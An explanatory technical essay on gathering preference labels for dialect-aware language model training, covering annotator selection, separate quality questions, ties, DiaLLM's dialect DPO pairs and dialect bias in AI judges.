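Most methods for training on disagreement need information that preference datasets rarely contain, such as who cast each vote and whether that person would cast it again. Developers can collect it, but each change to the collection has a cost:

| Change | Effect on disagreement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Send dialect items to speakers of the dialect | Reduces misreadings | Finding speakers and checking their knowledge |
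| State the audience and setting | Reduces disagreement from an underspecified task | Someone has to decide what they are |
| Ask about correctness and style separately | Stops annotators from answering different questions | More time per pair, and a rule for combining the answers |
| Allow "no preference" and "cannot judge" | Removes forced guesses | Fewer usable pairs |
| Repeat some items | Measures slips without reducing them | Judgements that add no new pairs |
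| Keep each annotator's labels and background | Helps separate individual taste from group differences | Consent and privacy |

### Finding the right annotators

Developers already assign some work to specialists. Wang and colleagues required annotators to have a relevant degree for science questions, work experience for programming questions and fluency for questions in other languages. They describe no similar requirement for dialects of English. The best evidence for adding one comes from Arabic, where annotators generally detected sarcasm best in their own dialect or in the Egyptian dialect, which is widely known.

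If one annotator in ten speaks AAE, a developer has to screen about 30 people to find three speakers. The developer could instead keep the mixed pool and give the speakers' votes more weight, a correction Xu and colleagues borrow from survey research. Suppose 90% of the people who write AAE prompts speak AAE, and 70% of speakers and 30% of other annotators choose the dialect answer, as before. Reweighting 100 votes to match the users raises the dialect answer's share from 34% to 66%. But the ten speakers now carry 90% of the weight, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 12 equally weighted votes. Routing the pairs to speakers makes much better use of the same budget.

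Routing can also create differences that have nothing to do with dialect. One company managed Wang and colleagues' annotators for general, science and programming questions, and their combined scores clustered around a clear preference for one answer. Another company managed the multilingual annotators, whose scores clustered around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people to use the scale differently, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier. If a developer sent all AAE items to a separate company, a difference between the companies could be mistaken for a difference between dialect groups. Giving both groups some of the same pairs, including pairs without dialect, would help the developer detect this.

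### One question at a time

In the earlier experiment on vague questions, telling evaluators more about the user without also changing the answers raised agreement by at most a few points. Context is also only as accurate as the developer's knowledge of the user. Telling annotators that the bread question comes from a relaxed home cook would make them more consistent, but the developer would have made up the detail that the cook is relaxed.

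Asking about each quality separately is useful when an answer improves in one way and gets worse in another. In *Can Dialects Be Steered Like Languages?*, Elozeiri, Abassy and colleagues (2026) changed how two Arabic models wrote by adding a "dialect direction" to their internal activations. Two annotators per dialect scored each output from 1 to 5 for authenticity, fluency, coherence and formality. For one model's Moroccan Arabic, authenticity rose while fluency and coherence fell, and the average of the three dropped from 3.0 to 2.7. If the annotators had only picked the better output, those who cared most about authenticity would have disagreed with those who cared about coherence, and the reason wouldn't have been clear from their votes.

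Even dialect speakers who are asked about each quality separately don't always agree. For *Alexandria* (2026), a dataset for translation into 13 Arabic dialects, native speakers agreed almost perfectly on whether a translation got grammatical gender right (0.97), but less on whether it kept the meaning (0.45) or sounded fluent and dialectal (0.56). The gender figure uses a different statistic, so it can't be compared exactly with the other two. Those two measure the reliability of the raters' average score, so individual raters agreed even less.

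The developer then has to combine the answers, and a careless rule can undo the separation. *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation* (2026) treats meaning and dialect as independent qualities, but its AI judge awards up to 50 points for each and adds them. A translation that conveys the meaning perfectly but has no trace of the dialect could therefore tie with one that is mediocre in both respects. The scoring rules in *Jais 3* (2026) avoid this by capping the overall score at 3 if a translation into dialect is mostly in Modern Standard Arabic. That makes sense when the task specifies a dialect, but the bread question didn't, so a similar cap would penalise answer A unfairly.

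### Ties and abstentions

A tie option shows how often annotators see no difference. In one comparison for *DiaLLM*, annotators judged which of two models sounded more like Indian English and called a tie in 28 of 50 judgements. Without that option, they would have had to pick a model in those 28 cases, and many of their choices would have been guesses. However, ordinary DPO can't learn from ties, and hurried annotators may use them to avoid thinking.

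An annotator who can't read AAE should be able to answer "cannot judge" instead of calling the answers equally good. Wang and colleagues offered "neither response is valid", which is a judgement about the answers, and dropped a pair if even one annotator chose it. If a developer treated "cannot judge" the same way, and each of five annotators had a 10% chance of choosing it on a dialect pair, the developer would lose 41% of those pairs. It is better to discard the vote, keep the pair and find another annotator.

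Abstentions can also distort the results. In *DialectLLM*, AI judges could answer "N/A" if a text had no relevant dialect features, and the researchers left those cases out of the scores. Smaller models sometimes failed completely, for instance by writing Tagalog when asked for Philippine English. The judges abstained on such failures, so leaving them out gave the smaller models a slight advantage. Developers should report how often annotators abstain, and on which items.

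### Repeats and records

A developer needs roughly 335 repeated judgements to estimate a consistency rate of about 68% to within 5 percentage points either way, and more if a few people supply most of them. That is affordable for a whole dataset, but dialect pairs need their own repeats because people may judge them less consistently than ordinary pairs.

Keeping an anonymous identifier with each label takes almost no effort, and without it researchers can't answer some questions. Jha wanted to compare groups of annotators in two more datasets, but HelpSteer2 had no identifiers, and PRISM assigned each conversation to one participant, so no two people had judged the same item. A good dataset therefore also needs some items judged by more than one annotator.

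Background data are more sensitive. In a small project, the only speaker of a dialect is easy to identify, even without a name. Elozeiri and colleagues collected only the personal details that the company supplying the annotators needed for payment and administration. Xu and colleagues argue for collecting more, and cite an analysis which found that major developers had almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds after 2022. A reasonable compromise is to ask annotators, with their consent, which varieties they grew up with and read easily, and to restrict access to the answers. This is more useful than asking about race, which doesn't determine how someone speaks.

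### When the label is perfectly clear

*DiaLLM* tests what happens when there is no doubt about which answer should win. It trained models to write Australian, Indian and Northern British English. A rule-based program rewrote winning answers from the public dataset UltraFeedback in each variety. Every DPO pair then matched a rewritten answer with its standard original and marked the dialect version as the winner. Each variety had between 11,800 and 18,400 pairs.

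No annotator chose between the versions, so these labels contain no disagreement. They record the researchers' rule, which favours dialect regardless of what the user asked or how they write. They also reward any mistakes the rewriting program made. In principle, DPO has no finite optimum on such pairs, so it keeps pushing the model towards dialect.

The researchers recruited two native or near-native speakers of each variety to judge the results for Llama 3.1 8B. Instead of asking which answer was better, they asked which "sounds more dialectal". Phi-4, a language model from Microsoft, judged the same answers, with and without a list of the variety's grammatical features. The table shows how often each judge chose the first model in the comparison, leaving out people's ties:

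| Comparison | Judge | Australian | Indian | Northern British |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on dialect answers, against an ordinary assistant | People | 48% | 84% | 87% |
| | Phi-4 | 43% | 71% | 32% |
| | Phi-4 with feature list | 81% | 96% | 60% |
| Model trained on one variety, against one trained on all three | People | 34% | 71% | 85% |
| | Phi-4, with or without list | 100% | 100% | 100% |

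People clearly noticed the Indian and Northern British training but not the Australian. The first comparison tested supervised fine-tuning and the other tested reinforcement learning, so neither involved DPO. When annotators chose the most dialectal answer from DPO and two reinforcement-learning methods, DPO got 50% of the votes for Indian English and 52% for Northern British, compared with 33% by chance. But the two Indian English annotators picked the same method on only 3 of 25 prompts, so this is weak evidence for DPO.

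A separate count of dialect features suggests that DPO added little. Most of the visible dialect appeared during supervised fine-tuning. DPO then raised the density of features in one model family, left it almost unchanged in another and lowered it in the third. This may be because DPO started from models already trained on the same dialect answers, or because the two answers in each pair mean nearly the same thing, and training on such pairs often makes both less likely. Even after all the training for a specific variety, the count found a dialect feature in only 38% of Indian English answers, 10% of Northern British and 3% of Australian, though it was designed to exclude doubtful cases.

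The new question was also ambiguous. The instructions explained "more dialectal" as "closer to how a speaker of that variety might naturally respond", but an answer full of dialect features can sound strongly dialectal and still be unlike anything a speaker would say. One reinforcement-learning method earned the highest reward for dialect features but was the least likely to be judged the most dialectal. When annotators compared it with plain fine-tuning, the answers they chose had more contractions than the ones they rejected but did not clearly differ in dialect features, so the annotators seem to have favored natural speech.

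More importantly, nobody asked the annotators which answer they wanted to receive. A speaker can recognise an answer as good Indian English and still prefer a standard one, as many AAE speakers did in the experiment with scripted agents. *DiaLLM* makes the more modest argument that speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, but its DPO pairs don't teach a model to offer one. To do that, a developer could add a request for either dialect or standard English to each prompt, and the answer in the requested variety would win. Those labels would be clear and match what the user wanted.

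A similar rule worked well for whole languages. Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Fanar An Arabic-Centric Multimodal Generative AI Platform*, found that their model sometimes replied in the wrong language. They corrected this by balancing the Arabic and English preference data and adding wrong-language replies as rejected answers. In this case they could safely assume what users wanted, since few people who ask a question in Arabic want an answer in English.

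### AI models as annotators

Recruiting speakers is slow, so developers often have a language model choose the better answer instead. Jha had three AI models judge 2,500 pairs each, in both orders, and each model finished within about two hours on a single workstation.

Abbas and colleagues tested this approach before using it to label Arabic data. Their AI judge, Llama 405B, agreed with people on about 87% of roughly 700 prompts. That figure overstates how well it would do on close choices, because the judge only had to find an improvement on an answer that people already disliked. The researchers selected prompts where users had disliked their model's answer and the judge had also scored it below 7 out of 10. They then generated new answers with other models, let the judge pick the best, and asked five or six people to rate the old and new answers.

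The scoring also favored agreement. Each "like" counted as +1 and each "dislike" as −1, and the researchers counted a disagreement only if the old answer's total was higher, so ties counted as agreement. They reported no separate figures for dialects and still relied on people for nuanced cultural questions.

Agreement with a majority also doesn't show whether a judge can detect when people are divided. Zhang and colleagues ran an AI judge on MultiPref and recorded how often it named a winner instead of a tie. It named one for 73.8% of the pairs where annotators' preferences diverged and 73.1% of those where they agreed on a winner. The figure was 42.6% for pairs that most annotators had called a tie, so the judge did detect some close calls. On HelpSteer2, it named a winner somewhat less often for diverging pairs (57.3%) than for agreed ones (64.6%).

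A single human annotator would also pick a winner on many divided pairs, so the judge's choices aren't necessarily wrong. But a developer who replaces four people with one judge loses any sign that the four would have disagreed. Running the judge several times doesn't recover that information. When Jha swapped the order of the answers, the three judges reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of pairs, but those reversals come from the layout of the prompt, not from differences in taste.

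An AI judge can also match some people better than others. Jha's three judges agreed with the crowd's majority labels more often than with the experts', by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The gap was smaller for the judges that were less sensitive to order, and it shrank to between 2.2 and 4.3 points when Jha included pairs on which a judge's verdict had changed. The gap may not reflect a similarity between the judges' preferences and the crowd's, because the two experts disagreed with each other on half of all pairs, and if their majority labels are noisier than the crowd's, any judge would match them less often. Still, developers who report that a judge "agrees with humans" should specify which group of people they compared it with.

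Zhang and colleagues found a bias against clarifying questions in WildBench, and the same bias appeared in a second test. An AI judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several readings of a vague prompt, and 6.9 to answers that asked the user what they meant. A chatbot that answered the bread question by asking which variety the user wanted might also lose marks.

### AI judges and dialect text

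Tests of AI judges on dialect text give mixed results. In *Cultural Benchmarking of LLMs in Standard and Dialectal Arabic Dialogues* (2026), the average gap between an AI judge's scores and people's was mostly below one point for four Arabic dialects, but wider for the model that translated worst. *Assessing Thai Dialect Performance in LLMs with Automatic Benchmarks and Human Evaluation* (2025) reports a correlation of only 0.54 between an AI judge and native speakers on fluency in Lanna, a northern Thai dialect, so the researchers stopped using AI judges.

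After Elozeiri and colleagues steered the model towards dialect, the annotators' average score for the Moroccan outputs fell by 0.3 points, while the AI judge's average rose from 2.9 to 4.1. The judge's scores reflected the stronger dialect but not the damage to fluency and coherence. Phi-4's unanimous verdicts in the *DiaLLM* table may reflect the same weakness, but the two Australian annotators rarely agreed with each other, so they aren't a reliable standard either.

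Comparing two answers side by side, which is how preference pairs work, may make dialect bias worse. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) gave three models 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in AAE and one in standard English. The models rated each tweet on traits such as intelligence, politeness and articulation. They generally rated the AAE versions worse, and the gap was larger when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size grew by 52%.

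In side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialects widened the gap further for two of the three models. In the experiment by Sap and colleagues, by contrast, human annotators who knew a tweet's likely dialect thought it less likely to offend anyone. An instruction that helps human annotators could therefore make an AI judge more biased. These ratings were of tweets, not chatbot answers, but developers who use AI judges on dialect pairs should at least try having them score each answer separately.

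Separate scoring won't remove the bias. In an audit for *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the AAE and standard versions of the same text received different sentiment labels in 15% to 53% of pairs. Models can also favour one dialect over another within the same country. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026), several models preferred a prestigious Egyptian dialect to a less prestigious one about 80% of the time. A judge that handles Egyptian Arabic well on average may therefore still rate some Egyptians' speech as inferior.

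Many of these judges were small or older models, and newer ones probably read dialects better. They are already useful for finding false claims and broken text. But developers would still have to ask AAE speakers whether they want a chatbot to answer in AAE, because improving a judge's reading of the dialect wouldn't answer that question.

### An instruction for the bread pair

Here is a short instruction that applies most of these changes:

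> Someone asked a general-purpose chatbot this question in African American English (AAE). They did not say which variety of English they wanted in reply. In AAE, "be working" describes what usually happens and is not a mistake.
>
> 1. Is the advice in each answer correct? (Yes / No / Cannot judge)
> 2. Does each answer sound natural in the variety it uses? (Yes / No / Cannot judge)
> 3. If you had asked this question, which answer would you rather receive? (A / B / No preference / Cannot judge)
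> 4. Would the other answer also be acceptable to you? (Yes / No)
>
> Do not use length to break a tie.

Anyone who can look up facts about yeast can answer question 1. The other questions should go to AAE speakers, and some of them would see the same pair again a few days later.

| Ambiguity | After the instruction |
|---|---|
| Is "be working" an error? | Removed |
| Does the rule about following the prompt's language cover dialects? | Removed, because question 3 asks for a personal preference |
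| Does "better" mean more accurate or more pleasant? | Removed |
| Did the annotator have to invent a preference? | Mostly removed |
| Is a chatbot a formal setting? | Remains |
| Did the person who asked want a reply in AAE? | Remains |
| Would the annotator rather choose the variety each time? | Remains |

A developer could check whether the note on grammar nudges annotators towards B by leaving it out for half of the speakers, who shouldn't need it.

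The developer still has to turn the speakers' judgments into training data. Suppose that six of nine AAE speakers choose answer A, two choose B and one has no preference, but eight of the nine find both answers acceptable. If DPO is trained on the six votes against two, its target at β = 0.1 favours A by a factor of about 59,000, which would nearly eliminate B even though almost everyone accepts it.

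Another option is to write a third answer that is false, such as "Yeast works fast in the cold", and train on two pairs in which A and B each beat it. The model then learns that both answers are good without learning to prefer either variety. It will probably keep any preference it started with, so a developer who wants users to be able to choose would also need pairs in which the user asks for one variety or the other.
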